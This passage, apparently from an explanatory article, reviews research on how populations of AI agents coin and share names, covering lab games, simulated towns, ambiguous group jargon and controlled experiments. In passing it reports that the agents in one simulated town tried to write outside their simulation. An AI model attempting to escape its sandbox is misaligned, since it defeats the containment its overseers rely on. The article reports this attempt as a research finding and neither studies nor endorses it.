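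A visible majority can be a focal point if the players want to match. Most of Schelling's respondents voted for Robinson on the second ballot because they could see that he had narrowly led on the first. De Marzo's agents did not have the goal of matching, so their agreement doesn't show that they expected anything of each other. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results showed "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents could already work together on complex tasks.

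### Names that agents coin for themselves

In these experiments, the researchers chose what the agents would name and which names they could use. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) studied agents that made these choices themselves. They tracked names in 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

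Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few became shared. An agent was more likely to adopt a name it had been exposed to, and adoption was highest close to the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, though one town also had a burst of naming when its agents tried to write outside their simulation.

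The laboratory results therefore overstate how often a new name catches on. Ashery's agents had to name one thing, chose from a short list and lost points whenever their choices differed. But an agent in a simulated town can coin a name that nobody else needs, or describe the thing instead.

In follow-up experiments, Price and colleagues used objects with no distinguishing features. The agents still introduced labels for them, and independent populations settled on different labels. Because nothing about the objects suggested a name, each population's choice must have depended on its own history or on the agents' habits.

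### What a newcomer can work out

A convention like this is useful to members, but an outsider has no way to infer it. If a group has settled on one of ten letters, a new agent that doesn't know which one has a one-in-ten chance of matching at its first meeting. Private conventions from self-play cause the same problem, although agents learn those in training rather than in conversation.

In the game with Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 that failed to match at their first meeting switched to the partner's letter 97 per cent of the time. A newcomer that switched would match everyone from its second meeting onwards. This doesn't help a stranger who has only one chance to choose, such as somebody trying to meet a partner in New York.

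An outsider can do better if the convention is based on a cue that the outsider also finds salient. A newcomer to one of the groups that settled on A might well guess A, as all 40 Claude copies did when they tried to pick the same letter. Other models might not guess A. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, about half of the models' answers to the same kind of question were E.

Conventions that agents develop outside the laboratory also vary in how much they reveal:

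| Convention | Meaning within the group | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on a message | "I have read this" | How people commonly use the emoji |
| "STOP" or "HOLD" on a message board | An instruction with practical force | The ordinary meaning of the word |
| "The ledger remembers" | Past actions will count against you | A metaphor that hints at the meaning |
| "Cold hands" | Independent reviewers | Very little |

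*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes organisations of agents that shared a message board during training. The agents' use of the thumbs-up emoji rose from about 0.5 to 8 reactions per run, and they often used it to show that they had read a message. People already use the emoji that way, so the agents didn't have to invent this meaning.

Baronchelli describes the other three. "Cold hands" and "the ledger remembers" arose in Emergence World, where researchers let eight small groups of agents interact for days or weeks. "STOP" and "HOLD" come from a message board that agents discovered during OpenAI evaluations. An outsider would understand these two words but might not know which agents could use them or whether others had to obey.

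A preference for short names may make a group harder for outsiders to understand. Replacing a description with a name saves the group effort, but a stranger could often have understood the description.

Agents can also use the same word without meaning the same thing by it. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that when agents coordinate successfully, most studies don't check whether they interpret their signals the same way. For example, two agents might both use "cold hands" for reviewers, while only one takes it to exclude reviewers who helped plan the work. The difference would cause no trouble until they had to decide whether to use such a reviewer.

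### Why a name spread

Observing groups of agents can show which names they coin and how far those names spread, which one-shot experiments cannot. It provides much weaker evidence about why a name spread. Agents that often see a name may adopt it because of that exposure, or because they are working on the same project and need a name for the same tool. Short names may spread because they are short, or because agents tend to give short names to things they mention often.

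Two agents in a town that are built on the same model can coin the same name independently, just as 37 of 40 Claude copies can choose 42 without any contact. An observer could mistake this for a name spreading from one agent to the other. Communities may also differ because of who joins them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) favours this explanation for the distinct language of AI agent communities over the idea that members adapt to their group.

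Repeated runs would help distinguish a regular pattern from an accident, but Baronchelli notes that the Emergence World researchers ran each world only once. The burst of naming in the town that tried to write outside its simulation is also a single case. The attempt may have created a need for new names, or something else may have prompted both the attempt and the naming.

Experimenters can test the effect of conversation more directly by controlling who talks to whom. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs with eight agents in two groups of four. The researchers measured how much more the agents' wording overlapped within groups than between them. Zero means that agents resembled their own group no more than the other one. These are the results for two scenarios:

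| Condition | Greenfield, round 5 | Greenfield, round 30 | Riverton, round 5 | Riverton, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents talked only within their group (one of two such conditions) | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.019 | 0.061 |
| Agents worked alone | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

The agents that worked alone started with a similar gap because the two groups had different briefs, but that gap didn't grow. The gap did grow when agents talked only within their group, and it stayed at zero when all eight could talk to each other. This is good evidence that talking within groups made their wording diverge, although the measure counts all shared words and can't show whether the agents had agreed on names for particular things.
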